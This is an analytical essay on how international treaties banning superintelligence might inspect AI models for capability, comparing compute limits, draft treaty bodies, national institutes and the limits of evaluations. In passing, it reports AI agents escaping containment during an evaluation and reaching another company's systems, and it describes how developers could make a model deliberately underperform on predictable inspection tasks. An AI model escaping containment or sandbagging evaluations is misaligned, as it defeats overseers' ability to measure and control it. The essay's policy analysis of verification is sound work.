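# International inspection of AI models for capability, and what it costs states in sovereignty

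## What is a capability inspection, and why would a treaty need one?

In a capability inspection, an outside body tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do and compares the result with a limit that states have agreed on. The idea is part of proposals for an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than people at practically all mental work. Some of these proposals would ban models above a certain level of ability, so someone would have to measure whether a given model exceeds it. No such treaty is in force, and no international body has the power to run such tests.

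An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts gradually during training. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them can run the model, and the weights can be copied like any other file. Developers save the weights at intervals during training, and each saved version, called a checkpoint, is itself a working model. Training compute is the total arithmetic used to produce the weights, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It excludes inference, the computation done when running the finished model.

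The treaty sets a prohibited capability level, which no model may reach. An international body, the inspectorate, tests and inspects models, mainly through capability evaluations. A capability evaluation is a set of tasks and a scoring rule for estimating what a model can do. A declared model is one whose existence its state has reported to the inspectorate.

AI companies already set capability thresholds for themselves, and their record suggests why a treaty would need outside inspectors. Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access*, recounts how the AI company Anthropic promised stronger precautions for any model that could "significantly help" certain groups make chemical or biological weapons. In April 2026, Anthropic conceded that a new model met that wording if read very literally, but said the model did not pose the level of risk it had in mind.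 It rewrote the threshold in May. Anthropic may well have been right about the risk, but a rival state could hardly rely on a limit that the developer itself can reinterpret and rewrite.

States would find it hard to agree on a prohibited capability level even with an examiner in place. The OECD, reporting on expert talks about risk thresholds at the AI Action Summit, noted that "capability threshold" has no universally accepted definition. The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Its paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector can test for that by letting a model try, so a usable prohibited level would have to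 name a lesser ability that comes earlier and can be measured safely.

### One inspection, from declaration to consequence

Suppose a treaty bans any model that can complete, without human help, a machine-learning research project that would take a skilled team a month. A company in a member state plans to train a large model.

The government declares the model before training starts and tells the inspectorate where the run will take place and how much compute it will use. The MIRI draft has a similar provision for any run above 10²² FLOP, which requires a state to submit an estimate of the total compute and give the inspecting body supervised access to all the training code and data. Inspectors may read this material at the facility but may not carry storage devices away.

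Partway through the training run, the inspectors ask for a checkpoint. They connect it to a harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions, and assign it increasingly long research projects. They also try different prompts, better tools and more computation. This work, called elicitation, is needed because the treaty limits what the model can do at its best, which a careless test would underestimate.

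The inspectors then report whether the checkpoint scored above the threshold, below it, or too close to it to call. A low score is weaker evidence than it looks, because it may reflect either the model's limits or a test that failed to draw out its abilities, as *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns.

If the inspectors accept the low score, training continues until the next checkpoint is due. If the score is high, the inspectorate orders the company to stop, and someone must decide whether to seal or delete the weights. The government may dispute the finding. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body can pause a run when monitoring shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors" and keep it paused until it judges that the run can safely continue. Scher and colleagues don't specify a test score for using that power, and they define the legal limit as an amount of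 compute.

### Why drafters count operations

Scher and colleagues write that they "would prefer" to limit training by the capabilities of the trained system, but that nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before someone trains it. They limit compute instead, because a developer can state the amount in advance and an inspector can check it. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), compute became the usual proxy for capability because governments can quantify it, detect it and deny it to others, and because few firms make the chips. Scher and colleagues also argue that a numerical cap avoids disputes over wording, as the 150-kiloton cap on underground nuclear tests did in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974.

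Their draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller runs alone. The ceiling is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The European Union's AI Act sets a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which Bello stresses is also a proxy. Above that threshold, the law presumes a model has "high impact capabilities" without anyone having tested for them.

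But the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling as researchers find better training methods. The MIRI draft cites a historical estimate that it falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ after t years. The table shows this alongside the time such a run would take on 16 H100 chips (an Nvidia processor for AI), the largest cluster the draft allows outside monitored facilities. The times are based on the draft's estimate that 10²² FLOP takes about a week on that hardware.

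| Years from now | Compute for the same capability | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | about 100 weeks |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP | about 33 weeks |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | about 11 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | about 4 weeks |

After a little over four years, the compute needed drops below 10²² FLOP, and a developer could reach the capability without reporting anything. The ceiling on training compute weakens in the same way. Three years from now, a lawful run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, well above the European threshold.

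These figures assume a steady average rate, but progress is sometimes sudden. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, alone cut the necessary compute 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. It is also unclear whether better methods help small training runs as much as large ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates the same trend from benchmark scores, had too little data across different scales to determine this. The MIRI draft restricts research into better training methods to try to stop the necessary compute from falling, and it lets the treaty's organs lower the thresholds. Without both measures, a fixed compute threshold would lose its effectiveness within a few years.

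Further training of existing models opens another gap. Fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts a finished model with a short run, typically needs less than 1% of the compute of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP, 1% is 10²², the point where monitoring under the MIRI draft begins. For a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP, it is 10²³, the draft's separate cap on further training of models that predate the agreement. So most ordinary fine-tuning would stay below the limits, and some of it would not have to be reported. Yet the extra training that teaches a model to reason at length can take very little compute and still raise performance significantly, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP as of mid-2025, and the developers of many of them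 have released the weights openly, so those models cannot be recalled.

Inference widens the gap further, since a model that spends longer on each problem, or tries it many times and keeps the best answer, can match one with far more training. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives a hypothetical case in which repeated attempts and longer reasoning reduce the training compute needed for a capability from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10²⁴. That hundredfold reduction would equal four years of the drift in the table, yet no existing compute threshold attaches any duty to inference. *Beyond Training* still describes such thresholds as useful for picking out the models that deserve a closer look. Selecting models for the inspectorate to test seems the most defensible role for compute in a capability treaty, with the test results determining whether a model is lawful.

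OpenAI, one of the companies that any such limit would bind, has suggested a measure that lies between the two. Its *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits at successive capability thresholds and names perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as the most promising basis for them. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and a lower value is better. Developers can forecast a model's prediction error from its training compute fairly well, so a treaty could apply a perplexity limit before a training run, which it could not do with a limit on, say, hacking skill. But governments are not afraid of good text prediction itself, so tests on actual models would still be needed to link perplexity to the abilities they do fear.

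### The test comes after the training

The central difficulty of a ban defined by capability is that inspectors cannot measure an ability until at least part of the training that produced it is over. By then, someone already has the weights of a model with that ability. A compute limit, unlike a capability test, can forbid a training run before it starts.

Scher and colleagues argue that the world has to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would need to control the use of models as well as their training, and controls on use would be more invasive. Models can also be copied, which makes control harder. An inspectorate can order a company to delete a checkpoint, but it would struggle to show that no copy survives.

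Tests during training reduce the problem. If inspectors examine a checkpoint after every tenth of a 10²⁴ FLOP run, a model can train for at most 10²³ FLOP past the line before they see it. But even a short burst of further training can add a lot of ability. The gain from a given amount of compute varies, and the largest gain may come last, when the developer turns a raw text predictor into an agent that uses tools.

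Domestic policy usually relies on a test before release, which comes even later. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* covers the security incidents of 2026, including the OpenAI agents that escaped containment during an evaluation in July and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those incidents happened during testing, before the systems reached any customer. A treaty could leave a margin by setting the capability limit well below the point of real danger, so that a model slightly over the limit would be unlawful but still manageable. States would have to give up useful models to keep that margin, and nobody can say with confidence how wide it should be.

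Testing declared models also does not reveal undeclared ones, however good the tests are. To find those, the MIRI draft relies on tracking chips, monitoring power consumption, intelligence work and whistleblowers. These methods depend on dangerous training remaining large and visible, and the table above gives reason to doubt that it will. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI and favours a prohibition, conceded in Persuasion in June 2026 that better algorithms and hardware could make monitoring impossible within a few years, which he takes as a reason to act quickly.

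### What states would pay

When a state accepts an outside authority, as it would under such an arrangement, it loses some control, secrecy or freedom of action. Scholars of international relations call this loss a sovereignty cost, and use the idea to explain why governments so often choose soft agreements over hard ones. A hard agreement has precise rules, is legally binding, and lets a third party interpret and apply the rules. A soft agreement relaxes some or all of these features, and states find it easier to reach, partly because it intrudes on them less.

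Capability inspections are among the most demanding terms an agreement can include, and the diplomacy of 2026 has asked much less of states. In September more than twenty leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland. It asks UN member states to "explore creating" an institution that could enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Norway's prime minister likened the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But the appeal binds no one and specifies no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes, and neither the United States nor China was among the signatories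 at its launch. Those two governments have agreed on something narrower, a channel for reporting AI incidents, which the Slovenian newspaper Delo describes in *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* as the most concrete result of their September summit.

For AI inspection it helps to keep three costs apart, since a measure that lowers one may leave the others untouched.

Inspectors, and anyone who steals from them, can learn secrets incidental to the inspection, such as training data, methods, model weights and the layout of a facility. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information through verification among the downsides of their plan. Engineering can reduce this loss of secrecy, at least in principle.

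States would also lose some control over their own decisions. Under the MIRI draft, a run above 10²² FLOP may not begin until on-site American and Chinese inspectors have both approved it in writing. A government could trust the inspectors with its secrets and still object to asking their permission. Some legal scholars think critics exaggerate this loss, because a state consents to delegating the decision and gains some control over its rivals in return. This argument is stronger for the United States and China, which appoint the inspectors, than for other countries.

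The ban itself makes states lose military or commercial advantage, even if the inspectors leak nothing and never overrule anyone. A state ahead of its rivals gives up a lead it would otherwise have kept or widened, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement gives up the American lead. Within what governments call "sovereign AI", ICT4Peace (2026), a foundation that works on technology and security, considers national control over data centres and cloud services largely compatible with international coordination. It treats the ambition to train frontier-class models at home as a separate claim, and a prohibited capability level would limit that ambition.

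## Which international bodies have been proposed, and what could they do?

How much control a state gives up depends partly on who receives it. Some proposals would give authority over AI training to a council of two governments, others to an agency open to every country or to a network of national institutes. Under one plan, the international body would inspect governments and leave the inspection of models to them. In most of these designs, whether a model is lawful depends on an amount of compute, and the tests serve some other purpose, so a ban defined by capability could not simply copy them.

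### Two governments and a technical body

The MIRI draft treaty creates two bodies. The Executive Council sets policy and adopts the budget, and its only initial members are the United States and China, which also provide the funding. The Coalition Technical Body (CTB) does the daily work under a Director-General whom the Council appoints and can recall. The Council acts by consensus, and either member can veto any CTB decision. Other countries may join the treaty, but they have no vote unless the Council admits them as members.

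Scher and colleagues defend this as reflecting where power over AI lies, because no agreement would work without both countries. They add that rules can change quickly when only two governments have to approve them. Their proposal also centralises as little as possible. Each government runs its own verification effort alongside the CTB, because Scher and colleagues expect both to insist on their own analysis.

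If a French company plans a training run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half the legal maximum, France reports the run under Article IV, and CTB staff agree in advance on the small changes the company may make during training. Before the American and Chinese inspectors sign, they check that the code uses only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist. Once training starts, France must hand over any checkpoint the CTB asks for, including the finished model. If the CTB orders a pause because of what it sees, the order can cover a class of runs as well as this one.

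Article XIII lets the CTB require evaluations of any declared model that a developer has trained within the limits, and choose the methods. CTB officials run the tests at CTB facilities or in monitored data centres. Other governments may learn which tests took place and receive a summary, but they get the model only if its owner agrees. The Director-General can publish more if that seems necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. Scher and colleagues imagine officials testing for dangerous abilities in particular fields and searching the training data for signs that a developer is preparing a model to automate AI research. They also want the CTB to keep up with elicitation methods, since a new way of prompting could make an old model perform much better.

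The stated purpose of the Article XIII tests is to show whether the treaty's other limits, such as the compute thresholds and the boundaries of restricted research, need revising. This differs from enforcing a capability ban, although the arrangement described so far resembles the inspectorate that such a ban would need.

Suppose the French model matches systems that took ten times the compute. The company has broken no rule. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can lower the ceiling immediately, for example to 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it. The lower ceiling would stop the next training run of that size but not affect the French model, because neither Article IV nor Article XIII contains a power to seal or delete a finished model that scores badly.

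Compute also determines what counts as a breach. Article II defines superintelligence by what it could do, but presumes that any unauthorised training beyond the limits is intended to produce it. A training run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP therefore violates the treaty even if the resulting model is mediocre, unless the CTB has granted an exception for a use such as medical technology or self-driving cars. The presumption is useful because nobody has to prove what the model can do. It also means that the CTB could find alarming capabilities in a model trained within the limits and have no violation to report.

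The pause order is the only point where a finding about capability binds a developer directly, and it binds some developers more than others. Because the veto covers every CTB decision, the United States could lift a pause on an American run and China could lift one on a Chinese run, but France could not do the same for a French run. If one superpower lifted a pause, the other could respond by withholding its inspector's signature from the next run. No other state would have this leverage over either superpower.

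The United States and China would also learn more than any other country. Article XIII mentions summaries for governments, but Article X obliges the CTB to pass everything it receives or generates to those two states, unfiltered. Article XIII would presumably still prevent them from getting the French weights. The drafters would have to settle which article prevails for detailed test results, since a full record of what a model can do and how the testers drew it out is valuable in itself.

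A capability treaty could reuse much of this machinery after some redrafting. It would have to set a capability level and a consequence for exceeding it, and make the tests compulsory rather than leave them to the CTB's discretion. The tests would also have to cover models that Article XIII leaves out, including those trained below 10²² FLOP, whose developers report nothing, and the dozens of large models that already existed in 2025 and have not been trained further.

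### An agency in which superpowers can lose a vote

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. The treaty has the same compute thresholds, duty to hand over checkpoints and pause order as the MIRI draft, and its article on tests matches almost word for word. The two drafts differ mainly in who governs.

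One proposal assigns inspection to an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA). It would be structured like the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), with a conference in which each party has one vote, a smaller Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold five of the Executive Council's fifteen seats, and the conference would elect the other ten members, taking geography into account.

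No member has a veto. Most decisions need a majority, but appointing the Director-General and approving exceptions to the training limits need two-thirds. The quorum is ten members, so if only ten attend and vote, six can keep an emergency cut in the compute thresholds in force even if the United States and China both object.

Another difference, which developers would notice sooner, is that no national inspector has to sign before training starts. A run may go ahead if the ISIA has not replied within thirty days, although the agency can extend that period as often as it likes. Governments can appeal against excessive delay. The ISIA keeps what it learns about declared runs confidential unless it concludes that a run violates the treaty, in which case it must give every party enough information to judge whether a violation occurred. Any party can block an amendment, whereas under the MIRI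 draft the United States and China can amend the treaty for everyone.

For a middle power, the ISIA is the better option on nearly every count. The two countries whose membership matters most might well disagree. Scher and colleagues expect strong states to join only if the agreement serves their security and economic interests, and it is hard to imagine either superpower letting a majority of smaller countries stop its training runs. However, a council of fifteen is less likely than a council of two to deadlock on the cases that matter.

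The ISIA would also have to be created from scratch, because no comparable body for AI exists. As the annotations by If Anyone Builds It point out, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was already more than a decade old when the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970 gave it a role in checking compliance.

Membership is a separate problem for Taiwan, where manufacturers make most of the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan follow their agreement without being a member, as it does with the NPT. It already accepts nuclear inspections through a three-way arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

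### National institutes as the testers

Several governments already have AI safety institutes, public bodies that study and test advanced models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would rely on these institutes.

This treaty uses compute only to select the models that need attention. The institutes set and revise the compute threshold. They or other public bodies test each model above it at intervals during development, with deeper access than an ordinary user has, up to and including the weights. They may also require a safety case, a structured argument that the risks stay below a stated level. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management, which involves fewer secrets than testing the models.

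If an institute determines that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the state must ensure that development pauses. Of the designs here, this comes closest to a ban based on test results, because a bad result stops any model above the compute threshold. But "unacceptable risk" is a judgement, not tied to any measured level of risk. The proposal also leaves a gap for uncertain cases. It says institutes "should be convinced" that a model is acceptable, and it requires a pause when they determine that it isn't. An institute could easily be unconvinced that a model is safe but unable to show that it is dangerous, and the outcome would then depend on which provision governs.

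Letting each country test its own models is a bigger problem between rivals. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers expect institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own jurisdiction. Other countries would then have to recognise the results. The British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, but their governments were allies and the companies had volunteered. China had no official national institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work. An American government that distrusted a Chinese result could not simply repeat the test. The proposal suggests that an international institution might carry out on-site inspections to reduce suspicion between states. These inspections are optional in the proposal, but they would probably have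 to be the core of a treaty between the United States and China.

### Certified countries and shared laboratories

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a less direct role for the international body. As Scholefield and colleagues describe the plan, an International AI Organisation would set standards and certify jurisdictions that meet them. Governments would license companies to train models above a certain amount of compute, and cloud providers could refuse service to companies without a licence. To stay certified, a jurisdiction would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified jurisdictions.

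The international staff would mostly examine laws, licences and regulators, so states would need to share fewer secrets across borders. The penalty for failure is exclusion from members' markets, which would cost a state little if the members were all small economies but a great deal if they included the United States and China. Some evidence supports using trade this way. Scholefield and colleagues cite a 2022 study which found that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms.

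The certifier knows about the models only through the regulator it has certified. That regulator might test badly or go easy on a national champion, and the certificate would remain valid until someone outside noticed. Losing trade would also do little to restrain a weapons programme, though the plan covers only civilian AI.

Other drafters would settle the rivalry by giving the most advanced work to a single international laboratory. As Scholefield and colleagues summarize it, Tolga Bilge's draft treaty reserves models above 10²³ FLOP for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory and bans everything above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Miotti and Akash Wasil would let a Multinational AGI Consortium work above 10²⁴ FLOP (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly human-level ability in all areas). Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues also want a joint laboratory, but they would use levels of risk to decide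 which work is reserved for it and which is banned outright.

Such a laboratory might help an inspectorate recruit people who also want to build things. But it would be the only developer exempt from the rule, and if it belonged to the same organization as the inspectors, they would be examining their own colleagues. Scholefield and colleagues reject any exemption for an international research institute.

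The proposals in their review set thresholds for regulation ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Unusually, the campaign group PauseAI also proposes a capability threshold. It would regulate models that developers expect to exceed GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, though it concedes that this rule may be hard to enforce. A limit tied to a particular product can also become badly outdated, as this one has, because frontier models surpassed GPT-4 long ago.

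| Proposal | Who tests | What triggers a test | Access owed | After a bad result | Who is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | CTB officials | The CTB's choice, for declared models | Code, supervised access to data, checkpoints | Pause in training; possibly lower thresholds for later runs | Runs below 10²² FLOP; activities the CTB deems safe |
| ISIA draft (If Anyone Builds It) | ISIA officials | The ISIA's choice, for declared models | Code, supervised access to data, checkpoints | Pause in training; possibly lower thresholds, by majority vote | Runs below 10²² FLOP; safe activities, by two-thirds vote |
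| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | National institutes or other public bodies | Compute above a threshold, then set intervals | More than a user's access, up to the weights | The state must ensure a pause | Models below the threshold; ideally no military exemption |
| Certification of jurisdictions (Trager and colleagues) | National authorities; the international body checks the state | National licensing rules | Evidence that the state meets the standards | Loss of the certificate and of trade | Military AI |

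### What experts and governments asked for in 2026

The proposals reported in September 2026 were much more modest. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, two participants in a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese security experts published recommendations before the Trump–Xi summit. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed red lines around nuclear weapons, a shared definition of "meaningful human control", and a military hotline for AI incidents.

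The headline's comparison with nuclear safeguards is a little misleading. In nuclear policy, "safeguards" usually means IAEA inspection, but these recommendations include no inspectorate. They would restrain how governments use AI, and they resemble the hotlines and understandings the superpowers used to manage crises.

The American government's proposal had a similar scope. Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* describes a dialogue and a system for each government to notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The US Trade Representative said that export controls on chips were not part of the discussion. The incident channel that came out of the summit depends on each state's own account of what went wrong, and it gives the state receiving a notice no right to inspect for itself.

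Finland's president published an appeal to UN member states that relies on capability thresholds, so someone would have to determine whether a model had crossed one. The appeal does not specify whether the proposed institution would run its own tests or accept the findings of companies and national institutes, which would require very different institutions.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its current talks with China to develop joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare verification measures. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to build the technical capacity for verification together. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could let the two countries cooperate on a wider range of risks, because each would be more confident that the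 other was keeping its commitments.

Scher and colleagues set out a staged plan. The second stage includes secure channels between officials and annual confidential disclosures, in which the United States and China would tell each other the purpose and capabilities of their most consequential AI systems but withhold weights and algorithms. In the third stage, they would negotiate limits and try out methods for checking how chips are used. Outside officials would gain the right to test a model only in the fourth stage.

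By that measure, the September channel is an early step, and capability declarations look like the natural next one, because a state that has described what its model can do has given inspectors claims to check. But Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the political will did not yet exist, and the drafters still conceded this in their abstract when the draft appeared in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference in July 2026.

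### Whose staff should the inspectors be?

A treaty must also specify whom the inspectors work for. The Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University (AMC, 2026) compares the options tried in arms control.

Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each sent their own inspectors. American inspectors watched every truck that left a Soviet missile plant to confirm that none carried a banned SS-20, and Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Utah in the same way. The OPCW instead relies on about 100 international civil servants. The IAEA, also an international organisation, carries out some 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. AMC expects AI inspection to use another arrangement, probably a hybrid.

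The great advantage of bilateral inspection is that each government trusts its own inspectors, but it scales badly. If every country inspects every other, n countries need n(n − 1) inspection arrangements, or 2 for two countries and 90 for ten, while a single agency would need ten for the same ten countries. Bilateral inspection also puts a rival's employees close to the inspected site's most valuable secrets. Testing an AI model demands more of inspectors than checking whether a truck carries a missile, because the model's score depends partly on how skilfully they elicit its abilities. Two national teams could therefore examine the same checkpoint and honestly report different abilities.

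An international civil service would use one method and produce one result for everybody, but it would be difficult to staff. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. The annotations by If Anyone Builds It quote David Luan, who headed Amazon's AGI laboratory, as saying in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a huge computing budget. Testing a model takes less skill than building one, but good elicitation draws on much the same expertise, and the companies under inspection are competing for the people who have it.

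The workload would also be heavy. The IAEA averages a little over two activities per facility per year. An inspectorate that examined ten checkpoints from every monitored training run would visit fewer sites but do far more work at each.

History gives only loose guidance on which model to prefer. In *Who Watches?*, from a research sprint the AMC ran in April 2026, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues find that the number of parties to an agreement is the best predictor of the type of inspector it uses. This may be largely because two countries can manage without a secretariat. They also find that inspections by an institution play a disproportionate role between adversaries, which they take as a sign that the institution's credibility matters. This second finding is more relevant to the United States and China. Even so, they recommend starting with bilateral oversight between governments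 and AI laboratories while laying the groundwork for a multilateral body. Bilateral oversight would be quicker to arrange, but inspections by a laboratory's own government would prove nothing to a foreign one.

Under the MIRI draft, international officials run the tests, American and Chinese inspectors approve the training runs, and both governments check the results against their own intelligence. This mix of international and national oversight seems the most workable proposal for the two superpowers, since neither has to trust the other or rely wholly on the CTB.

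States other than the US and China might find the MIRI draft less appealing, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is a precedent for their complaint. *Who Watches the Watchers? What Arms Control History Tells Us*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the NPT one of the most lopsided bargains of the last century, because it put the burden of inspection on countries without nuclear weapons and left the arsenals of the powerful outside the same scrutiny. The MIRI draft is fairer in one respect, since the strongest states must submit their own training runs to the same limits and to each other's inspectors. But France would need both American and Chinese approval for a training run, and would have no vote on theirs.

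## Can a test show that a model is below a prohibited level?

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence by its ability to destroy humanity, which no inspector can let a model attempt. A simulation would not reliably test for this ability either, because it would have to reproduce how governments, armies and billions of people respond to an unprecedented attack. If a model won, it could mean that the simulation was too easy or, if the simulation was accurate, that a superintelligence already existed.

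If a treaty names a lesser ability instead of the dangerous one, that ability should be closely tied to the danger and leave governments time to act as models approach the limit.

### What inspectors could measure instead

The best-known candidate is the time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the American non-profit METR, introduced the measure and put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes for a 50% success rate. METR times professionals on most of its tasks and has experts estimate the rest.

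METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a model's work to what a new hire or freelancer could do without background knowledge of a project. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. Models do worse on messier work, so a model with a two-hour time horizon may not be able to do everything a person can do in two hours. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a limit based on these tasks would provide little direct information about a model's abilities in biology or military planning.

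The time horizon is appealing mainly because it grows fairly regularly. It has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), though METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) suggests that the pace may have risen to a doubling every four months in 2024. If the limit were 32 hours and the best model stood at 8, two doublings would remain. Governments would have a useful warning of about thirteen months at the slower rate, or eight at the faster one, if progress stayed near its average.

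Automating AI research is closer to what the treaty is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues warn that a system that could do it might find more efficient algorithms and so make up for limits on hardware. Inspectors could test for this with research engineering problems such as RE-Bench, a set of five that METR includes in its suite. But scores on so few problems can jump between model versions. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compares Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, 4.6. The success rate rose from 0% to 100% on a problem about training a small chatbot, and from 25% to 86% on one about how performance changes with scale.

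In most RE-Bench problems, a model optimises something against a known score. This leaves out much of what researchers do, such as deciding which question is worth a month's work. Inspectors could instead measure how much a model speeds up research inside the company that built it, which is closer to the real concern. But they would get that evidence only after the company had put the model to work and research had already begun to speed up.

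Current judgements about whether models can automate AI research are indirect. OpenAI's internal safety rules set two thresholds for AI self-improvement, "High" and the higher "Critical". The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) places all three models in that family below High. METR (2026) concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three, would not enable fully automated AI research. METR could not get a robust measurement of its own, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend.

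Simulated cyberattacks are easier to interpret. The model tries to break into a cyber range, which is an artificial computer network, and work its way to a target. If it reaches the target, it has demonstrated a dangerous skill, although a range with nobody defending it is easier to attack than a real network.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a range. One completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, the other in 6 of 10. A treaty that prohibited models that succeed in at least half of their attempts would allow the first checkpoint and ban the second, so inspectors could not assume that a result for one saved version holds for the next. Ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to show that the two differ in ability. If both had the same ability and succeeded nine times in total across the 20 attempts, a gap at least this large would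 arise by chance about 37% of the time.

A ban on models that can complete these cyber ranges would already outlaw existing models. Harder ranges would fix that, but hacking skill is a poor measure of superintelligence, because a model might be excellent at hacking and mediocre at nearly everything else. Defenders also want models that can find weaknesses in their own networks.

Because models' abilities are so uneven, a treaty would probably have to set several limits and prohibit any model that exceeded one of them. Research automation seems the most important capability to limit and the hardest to measure. The time horizon is the most developed measure, so it best shows how a numerical limit would work in practice.

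### Why a low score proves little

A model that completes a task fairly can do it, but a failure may only mean that the testers chose a poor prompt, gave the model the wrong tools or stopped it too early. OpenAI calls its own evaluations "a lower bound", as Bello notes. An inspector has to check that a successful model did not cheat or already know the answer, but to confirm an inability, the inspector would have to rule out every better way of getting the model to do the task, including methods nobody has invented yet.

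The harness alone can make a large difference to a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with another harness, which used features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's working context.

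The foundation treats the lower figure as the like-for-like comparison between companies, which is sensible for ranking models. An inspector enforcing a ban needs the higher figure, because the treaty would limit what the model can do, and with the right software it could do almost everything in the benchmark. Inspectors with only the standard harness would have missed more than a third of the available score, with no sign that anything was wrong.

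To reduce this risk, METR first tries a new model on a small development set of tasks. It picks a harness, fixes failures that have nothing to do with ability, and then runs the main test. Afterwards it checks whether the model had a large enough computing budget and reviews suspicious successes. The process takes at least one to two weeks, and METR does not manage to do it for every notable model.

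Even perfect elicitation leaves statistical uncertainty. If a model fails a task ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. Inspectors would need about 300 straight failures to establish that the rate is below 1%. Even a low success rate matters for abilities such as escaping from a secure computer, where one success may be enough.

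The choice of tasks is another weakness. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that METR had only 14 tasks lasting between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025, and that their topics were public. A company could raise its score by training on similar problems, perhaps without intending to. Under a ban, companies would want low scores instead. If the tasks were few and predictable, a developer could make its model worse at them and leave its other abilities intact. The inspectorate would therefore have to keep a large stock of secret tasks and replace them often.

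### A worked example: a limit of 32 hours

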